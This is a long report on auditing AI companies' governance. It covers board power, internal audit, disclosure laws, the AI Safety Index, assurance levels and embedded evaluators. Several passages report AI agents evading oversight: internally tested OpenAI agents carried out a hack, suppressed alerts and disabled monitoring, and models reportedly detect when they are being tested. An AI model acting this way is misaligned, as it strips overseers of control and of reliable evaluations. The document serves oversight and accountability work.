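Google DeepMind has no equivalent. It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. An evaluator there who wants to take a concern above management has to reach Alphabet's directors, who also oversee its other businesses, including Google Search, YouTube and Waymo.

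### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI's old board would have scored well on most of these questions. The nonprofit's directors controlled the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. The board also heard from senior staff without the knowledge of the chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later said in a deposition that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that much of the material came from Mira Murati.

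On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday, Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, and eventually about 95%, signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

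The dismissal also put in doubt the $86 billion share sale that employees were waiting for, which the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead. Employees probably had other reasons to sign besides money, though nobody can now separate these motives. The directors had given them no explanation they could weigh, and many were loyal to Altman or feared that the company would collapse.

A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their powers. It also found that they had acted hastily, without warning important people or foreseeing that the dismissal would destabilise the company. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. The episode therefore tested the directors' formal power rather than a safety rule, and that power lasted less than a week without the staff's support.

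A board needs less support from employees to delay a model than to dismiss a chief executive. For a delay, they only have to keep working, and most would keep their shares and their chief executive. So Kolter's committee can have real power over releases even if its parent board could never dismiss Altman again. Anthropic's trust is in a harder position because it acts mainly by choosing and removing directors, and a fight over who runs the company could easily turn the staff against it.

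Whoever stops a launch should be able to explain the decision to staff the same day. An auditor can ask the directors who would write that explanation and which executive would support them in front of the staff. The auditor can also ask randomly chosen engineers what they would do if the board delayed their model for three months.

### The three-lines model and internal audit

Banks and many other large companies organise risk management in three lines. The people who do the work manage its risks day to day. A separate risk or compliance department sets standards for them and monitors their work. Internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors maintains the best-known version of the model, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies it to AI companies.

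At the hypothetical company, the evaluation and post-training teams would be responsible for testing the version customers will get. A risk office would decide which tests are good enough and watch for late changes. The internal auditors would compare each version number and date in the release log with the test reports and send the result to the directors. The auditors would not need to know how to train a model to do this, and they would have found the untested version even if the evaluator had said nothing.

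Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and reveal practices that don't work. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He notes that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, and that frontier AI developers do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk.

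The incidents of 2026 support his case. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors' chats for eleven months. In both cases the company had built a safeguard and failed to apply it everywhere. An internal auditor with a list of everywhere the models run could have asked which places each safeguard covered. Researchers and product teams are unlikely to volunteer for such dull work.

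An auditor's chance of finding a breach also depends on how many releases they check. If a company breaks its testing rule in one release out of ten, an auditor who examines ten random releases has about a 65% chance of finding at least one breach, and one who examines twenty has about an 88% chance. A developer has few enough major launches that its internal auditors could check every one and sample only the smaller updates.

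*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses four choices a company has to make: what the auditors cover, what technical information they see, whether they are employees or outsiders, and how often they work. These choices affect each other. Employees can see sensitive systems with less risk of a leak, but they depend on the company for their careers. An annual audit causes little disruption, but at the current speed of development it might examine a model that the company has already replaced.

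Schuett also notes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Capture is probably the worst of these problems, because a captured audit department reassures the board when it shouldn't. The usual protection is for the board, rather than the chief executive, to appoint the head of internal audit, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. Capable auditors will also be hard to hire, because an engineer who can spot a weak evaluation could earn far more by building models.

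It isn't clear that any frontier developer uses internal audit to check its safety framework. Large listed companies generally have internal auditors, who may spend most of their time on accounts and financial controls. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, while Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, has not. OpenAI named Robin Vince, the head of the bank BNY Mellon, chair of its board's audit committee in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. As a banker, he should know the three-lines model well, but his bank is an OpenAI customer, and OpenAI has not said whether his committee looks at anything besides finance.

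### Boeing's engineers

Aviation has long relied on employees who check their own company's work for the public. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to inspect every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing has always paid its engineers who do this work, but the FAA originally appointed them, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. From 2009 the FAA let Boeing choose and manage them, and much of their contact with the regulator then went through a company office.

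Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this newer system. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. The US House transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result, although some of the engineers who were supposed to represent the agency knew about it.

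In other cases these engineers did raise concerns with colleagues, including some about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation of MCAS. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and they did not reach the FAA. Both problems contributed to the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Boeing had some warning of problems with the arrangement. In a 2016 company survey, while Boeing was certifying the aircraft, 39% of the engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported such pressure. The engineers had a legal duty to the regulator and a government office to call, and most were probably conscientious. But managers who wanted the aircraft finished on time controlled their pay and their next assignment.

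An evaluator at an AI lab is in a weaker position than Boeing's engineers, who worked to detailed federal standards on aircraft that the FAA could refuse to certify. The evaluator usually applies standards the company wrote for itself, and no US agency has to approve the model before its release. But some evaluators can publish their results in a system card, while Boeing's engineers could not publish theirs.

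In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the engineers individually, protected their right to speak to FAA staff, and barred the company from interfering with their work. Boeing also moved them into a separate reporting structure. But in February 2024, an expert panel that reviewed the company for the FAA found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings. Direct access to the regulator doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on the 737 MAX's rudder cables after Boeing objected to a design change.

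An auditor at a lab should look beyond the organisation chart and find out who wrote the evaluators' last pay review. If the reviewer was also responsible for the launch date, the evaluators depend on that person's goodwill, whatever committee they formally report to. The auditor should also ask who would rank the evaluators if the company had to cut a tenth of its staff, and whether anyone outside the product teams could change the ranking.

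## What a company's published documents show

Six kinds of document that a company publishes contain useful information about its staff and practices. Outsiders can read these, though most will never see an evaluator's pay review or a committee's minutes.

| Document | What it can establish | What it usually omits | Penalty for a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | The rules in force on a given day, and sometimes who decides | The staff and computing power available to carry them out | Up to $1 million per violation for a large developer in California |
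| System card | Which tests the company reports for one model, and the results | Days allowed for testing, objections, and who approved the release | The same, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk |
| Risk report | The company's argument that its safeguards are good enough | Confidential evidence, and staff who disagreed | The same |
| Incident report | What happened, in what order, and which safeguard failed | Similar incidents, and who let the work continue | The same, with a separate penalty for failing to report |
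| Stock-market prospectus | Total staff, pay, voting control, and the risks the company admits | How many staff work on safety, and how long they get for tests | Investors can sue for their losses |
| Job advert | A vacancy, its duties and often its reporting line | Whether anyone got the job, and with what authority | Usually none, though California lets workers claim double damages if knowingly false claims about a job led them to move |

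The California penalties come from SB 53, which bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers blog posts as well as system cards, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Reading for staff and practice

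Some frameworks commit the company to very little. xAI's outlines procedures that the company "may utilize", in a passage quoted by METR. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks also provides a checklist of what a developer should share in one:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on release
- conditions for halting a release
- conditions for halting development
- thorough elicitation
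- the timing of tests
- accountability
- how the company updates the policy

METR found something on accountability in all twelve policies. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies, judged that xAI's framework has no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, and that Meta's gives the board no power over release decisions. An auditor who checked only whether each heading was covered would miss these gaps. None of the nine headings covers staff numbers, share of computing power or days allowed for testing, so a company could address all nine without disclosing whether it can carry out its policy.

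A system card is most useful when read alongside the previous model's card, because the comparison shows which tests are no longer reported. The timing of tests also matters. Of the nine companies in the index, only OpenAI disclosed when its external tests took place relative to internal use, and it indicated that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

Incident reports tend to be reliable on the sequence of events, since the victim can often contradict them. They are less reliable on how often incidents happen. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these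 incidents may have been trivial. An auditor should ask for the full list and the definition OpenAI used to compile it.

In the United States, a company faces heavier penalties for false statements in a prospectus than in its other published documents. Investors can sue over a materially false statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and directors and underwriting banks are also liable unless they made proper checks. A headcount in a prospectus is therefore more trustworthy than one in a blog post. The prospectus's risk warnings are weaker evidence, because a company includes them partly to protect itself from lawsuits.

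Although job adverts carry little legal risk, companies have some reason to write them honestly, because the people they hire will soon discover what the job is like. California requires most employers to include a salary range, so an auditor can compare what a lab offers an evaluator with what it offers a pretraining engineer of the same seniority, although the ranges leave out equity. If the same advert returns every few months, the company may be unable to fill the post or keep anyone in it.

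### Sorting the support for one claim

A risk report is an argument, and some parts of it may be much better supported than others. The company may show its evidence, for example by printing a test transcript or the text of an internal rule. It may describe evidence without publishing it, for example by giving a number that someone with access to its records could confirm. Or it may state a conclusion without giving readers anything they could check.

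Anthropic's August 31, 2026, post on its alignment and security work makes the same kind of claim about internal practice as its formal risk reports do. For example, it states that security came before product work that spring.

| What Anthropic wrote | Support | What would strengthen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work | Evidence described | Transfer dates from staff records |
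| Product teams paused most new features | Evidence described | A list of the paused features, with dates |
| Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer | Bare assertion, since the post does not list the conditions | The conditions, and the date each team met them |
| The work took priority over research where necessary | Bare assertion | One research project that it delayed, and for how long |

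Anthropic gives no evidence for any of the four claims. Outsiders can gather some evidence about the second, because product launches are public and dated. If Anthropic launched as many features from April to June as it did from January to March, that claim would look doubtful.

The number of engineers is more believable than the last two statements, although Anthropic published no records for any of them. About 150 people know whether they moved, and Anthropic could be penalized for a false figure if a court treated it as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. It doesn't risk a penalty by writing that security had priority where necessary, because it decides what was necessary.

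Anthropic's admission that the extra work did not cover its evaluations is easier to believe, since companies rarely invent their own failings. But it had already disclosed the resulting break-ins, so it conceded little more by admitting the cause.

### What the law makes companies publish

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and the European Union have their own rules.

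| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | In force since January 1, 2026 | In effect from January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main documents | A public framework, a public report with each new model, and summaries of internal-use risk for the state, normally every three months | A public framework and model reports, much as in California | A framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office |
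| Internal governance | Describe how the company makes sure it carries out the framework | Much the same | Assign responsibility for severe risks, and give those people adequate resources |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

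California's rule on internal governance requires a developer to describe how it reviews risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but it doesn't define a good review. A developer could comply by disclosing that its head of sales decides whether to go ahead. The developer then has to follow what it wrote, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the description vague.

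Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator can therefore check later whether a company removed material for a permitted reason or to avoid embarrassment.

The EU code includes many more commitments about staff. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks adequate staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise to promote a healthy attitude to risk, and the code mentions anonymous surveys on whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns. The code's risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The index's reviewers found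 that companies' thresholds are still rarely quantitative.

Most American documents lack these facts. Signatories to the code send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. An outsider can ask a company for the passage on resources that it sent to the AI Office, though the company may refuse. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

The penalties differ enormously. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, three percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

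### Enforcement so far

No frontier developer seems to have paid a penalty under any of these laws, and New York's hasn't taken effect yet. The most important case relies on older law. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

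Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 may not cover every internal policy, which could be one reason for relying on other laws. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

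OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has decided who is right, but if Bonta's account is accurate, outsiders without subpoena power will probably learn very little by asking the company.

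Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. He cites its early October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI had published less, he would have had less to use against it. This is a good argument for making publication compulsory, because otherwise a company that publishes more than its competitors takes on more legal risk than they do.

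The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded transparency from the company after the attack. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by thezvi, reports that eight states suing the company want a court to bar further tests of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

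### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Congress could replace many of the duties that states impose. Anthropic confirmed on October 16, 2026, that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department.

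Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators registered with the department would assess the labs periodically. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that labs could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours.

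States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. Wiblin says this would undo most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Wiblin says the order would lapse after 45 days unless the department proved its case again.

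Anthropic had set itself a higher standard in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws had made sense when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that this was no longer the case. He wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse releases, modeled on aviation regulation. In a proposal that month, Anthropic urged Congress not to override state law unless federal rules were at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures.

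Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, thinks the draft fails that test. He finds it weaker than the June proposal, and in places weaker than existing state law, for example on internal use and reporting deadlines. His criticism is hard for Anthropic to dismiss because he applies the company's own published standard. thezvi collects this and several other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

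Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with offering more than other labs had. But he noted that the evaluators would not need a government licence, and he expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering labs the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

A rival draft from June, by the US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits every six months by licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems. A lab that failed to comply could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, the draft would also block state laws on how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

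Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, believes Anthropic's draft would leave people less protected than they are now. He objects most to a provision that seems intended to stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model. Wiblin points out that the leaked text does not connect this provision to the section that overrides state law, so states would keep this power. If Anthropic connected the two, a state might no longer be able to get a court order halting a lab's dangerous tests.

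Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether labs can shut a model down. He also defended requiring a court's approval to halt a model, on the grounds that someone could abuse that power.

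As Cimino said, the damage threshold came directly from California law. In that law, SB 53, the threshold mainly determines which risks a company has to assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft also uses it to limit when the government can stop a model. thezvi objects that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen below the threshold. The objection seems right for stop orders, though Cimino says labs would have to report any model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

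The draft might help someone check staff practice, because evaluators would examine labs that now mostly describe themselves. But the evaluators would report to a single federal department, and if that department did nothing, state officials would have fewer ways to find out or act.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compares the companies' documents twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas. It used company documents, research, benchmark results and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

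Sixteen of the survey questions are about whistleblowing policies. Others cover internal use of models, safety teams, and the financial and governance ties between a company and its outside evaluators. Three of the four indicators for governance and accountability also cover whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and whether staff can safely use it. The fourth covers whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit.

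| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance grade | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The scores are safer to quote than the letter grades, because the institute's table gives OpenAI a C overall and its text gives it a C+. The institute's original report is also a safer source than NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, which at one point swaps two companies' ranks, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

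Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on their standards for investigating reports and their checks that the system works. The reviewers found that several companies' conduct did not match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

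A common objection to such an index is that it rewards companies more for what they disclose than for what they do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are true, and often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Answering its survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the five companies that answered took the first five places.

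The objection is only partly right, because the reviewers counted lawsuits, incidents and press reports against companies, and Z.ai failed on governance despite answering the survey. The White House scorecard by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, left out leaks and press reports. Mistral separately objects that the framework does not suit its practice of releasing models for anyone to download and modify. That may be fair for some technical safeguards, but it hardly explains why Mistral has no whistleblowing policy.

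The Hugging Face attack came less than six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The index had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI ran the broadest set of tests. That grade was a poor guide to what happened next. The attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, and the institute had identified a real weakness there when it advised OpenAI in writing to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use began.

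eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. An auditor may get more from the survey answers, which the institute prints in full. They are dated statements by the companies about internal practice, on subjects that system cards seldom cover, and the auditor can put the same questions to the staff who do the work.

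## Setting up an outside audit: access, independence and the right to publish

Published documents leave out most of what an auditor wants to know, so outside auditors need access to the company itself, which for now usually requires its permission. The two sides then have to agree on what the auditors will examine, what they can see, how long they have, who pays them and what they can publish. A company that keeps these terms narrow can get a reassuring report without falsifying anything.

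According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the field has no agreed rules on how evaluators work with AI companies or what their reports should include. Several evaluation groups have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions that includes disclosing how they ran an evaluation and any conflicts of interest.

### One model or the whole company

An auditor could test the model a company sells and find it safe while engineers run a stronger version on the company's own network, with fewer filters and access to internal code. The auditor's finding would be true of the model tested, but it would not show whether the company as a whole was operating safely.

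Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the finding no longer describes the system in use.
- Each part is safe alone, but the assembled system is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software links many of its small steps together.
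- The public product has strong security, but a thief can reach the model's weights through a research server.

They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The incidents of 2026 support this view. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, so an audit of its released products would probably not have covered them. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off only for contractors' chats, so an auditor who tested the customer product could have found the filters working.

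Some of these writers have a stake in AI auditing. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, now works at AVERI, an institute that studies it, and several co-authors work for evaluation groups that would get more business from wider auditing. Their argument about scope doesn't depend on these ties, but their estimates of cost and timing deserve more caution.

A company-wide assessment can still be limited to one danger. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk that AI agents inside a company might start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small operation of this kind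 but could not make it hard to shut down. The report is useful evidence about that risk, but it doesn't establish whether any of the four companies followed its safety framework.

### Access and time

With "black-box" access, an auditor can send a model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal material, such as samples of training logs and a version of the model without its safeguards. With "white-box" access, the auditor can inspect everything, including the weights.

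Asking more test questions won't help much if the model can tell that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. It is harder for a model to prepare for a review of logs from its ordinary work. To check a company's promises, an auditor also needs to interview staff and see records of how the company allocated computing power, who approved each release and what happened to objections.

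All this takes time, and companies often don't give evaluators enough. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine Astra before its public release. It reduced the scope of its work and then got only four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten, of the research group Palisade, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

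Auditors on a short visit can also easily miss that records are incomplete. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had left on schedule, they would have had to base their report on the incomplete set. An auditor should therefore ask for the right to extend the work when records are missing.

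### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports. As the level rises, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, an organisation chart and written statements from the company | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
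| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, decision records, compute records and interviews across several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
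| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, and hardware that can prove what it has run | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

To check the invented company's rule about testing before release, an auditor at AAL-1 reads the rule and a signed statement that the tests took place. At AAL-2 the auditor reads the release checklist, repeats a sample of the tests, asks the testers what happened, and checks that the tested version is the one customers got. At AAL-3 the auditor watches the company make the release decision and can search anywhere else for exceptions. At AAL-4 the auditor doesn't have to trust the company's logs, because nobody could alter them without leaving a trace.

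AAL-2 is the first level that helps much in checking whether a company keeps its commitments, because an AAL-1 auditor can't detect a difference between what the documents describe and what the staff do.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is that, to rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to know what every group of chips was doing. If a company has a million chips and can account for 98% of them, the other 20,000 could still train a large model. The auditor would also need records that mathematically tie a finished model to the data and chips that produced it, and monitoring that automatically detects when a change has made an earlier finding out of date. AAL-4 adds physical checks, such as taking some chips apart to look for tampering.

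The institutions for an AAL-3 audit are also missing. Such an audit needs several accredited auditors, an oversight body that receives their unredacted reports, and money from someone other than the company under audit.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than finding qualified people and getting access to records. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Anthropic could easily pay for an AAL-2 audit from its revenue.

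### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the best anyone had achieved. Anthropic's arrangement with METR now goes further in some respects. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

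Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic can't see the team's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is surely that a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

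Anthropic's other evaluators get less. The company is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve | SecureBio, for the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object | None named |
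| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much as in the second tier | METR |

Anthropic is also in the early stages of working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In September, it announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. SecureBio and METR work under very different terms, so when Anthropic cites an outside evaluator, readers need to know that evaluator's tier.

OpenAI ran a smaller trial first. For three weeks in the summer, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood worked at the company, testing its systems for monitoring agents, and found weaknesses in them. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it issued them stayed in the building.

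In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced agreements with METR and three other research groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
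- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it discovers.

Critics replied that this was not employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

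Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from the announcements.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fairly concludes that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge, though he considers the partners credible and welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them.

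The restrictions matter more for someone checking whether OpenAI follows its own rules than for Transluce, which mainly needs models and test data. An employee who knows that a team skipped a test can't tell an assessor privately if OpenAI has to join the conversation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn may have made some employees even warier.

METR has much of the access at Anthropic that AAL-2 requires. Apollo's four months at OpenAI may be long enough for AAL-2, but its assessment covers a narrow subject and OpenAI controls whom the assessors meet. Neither arrangement is close to AAL-3, because both companies can withhold some information.

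### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts told Reuters threatens the reviewers' independence. A company can pick a lenient evaluator, or drop one that was too harsh the year before. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a market of licensed verifiers. They note that the public learned of the summer's break-ins mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted such laws, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University.

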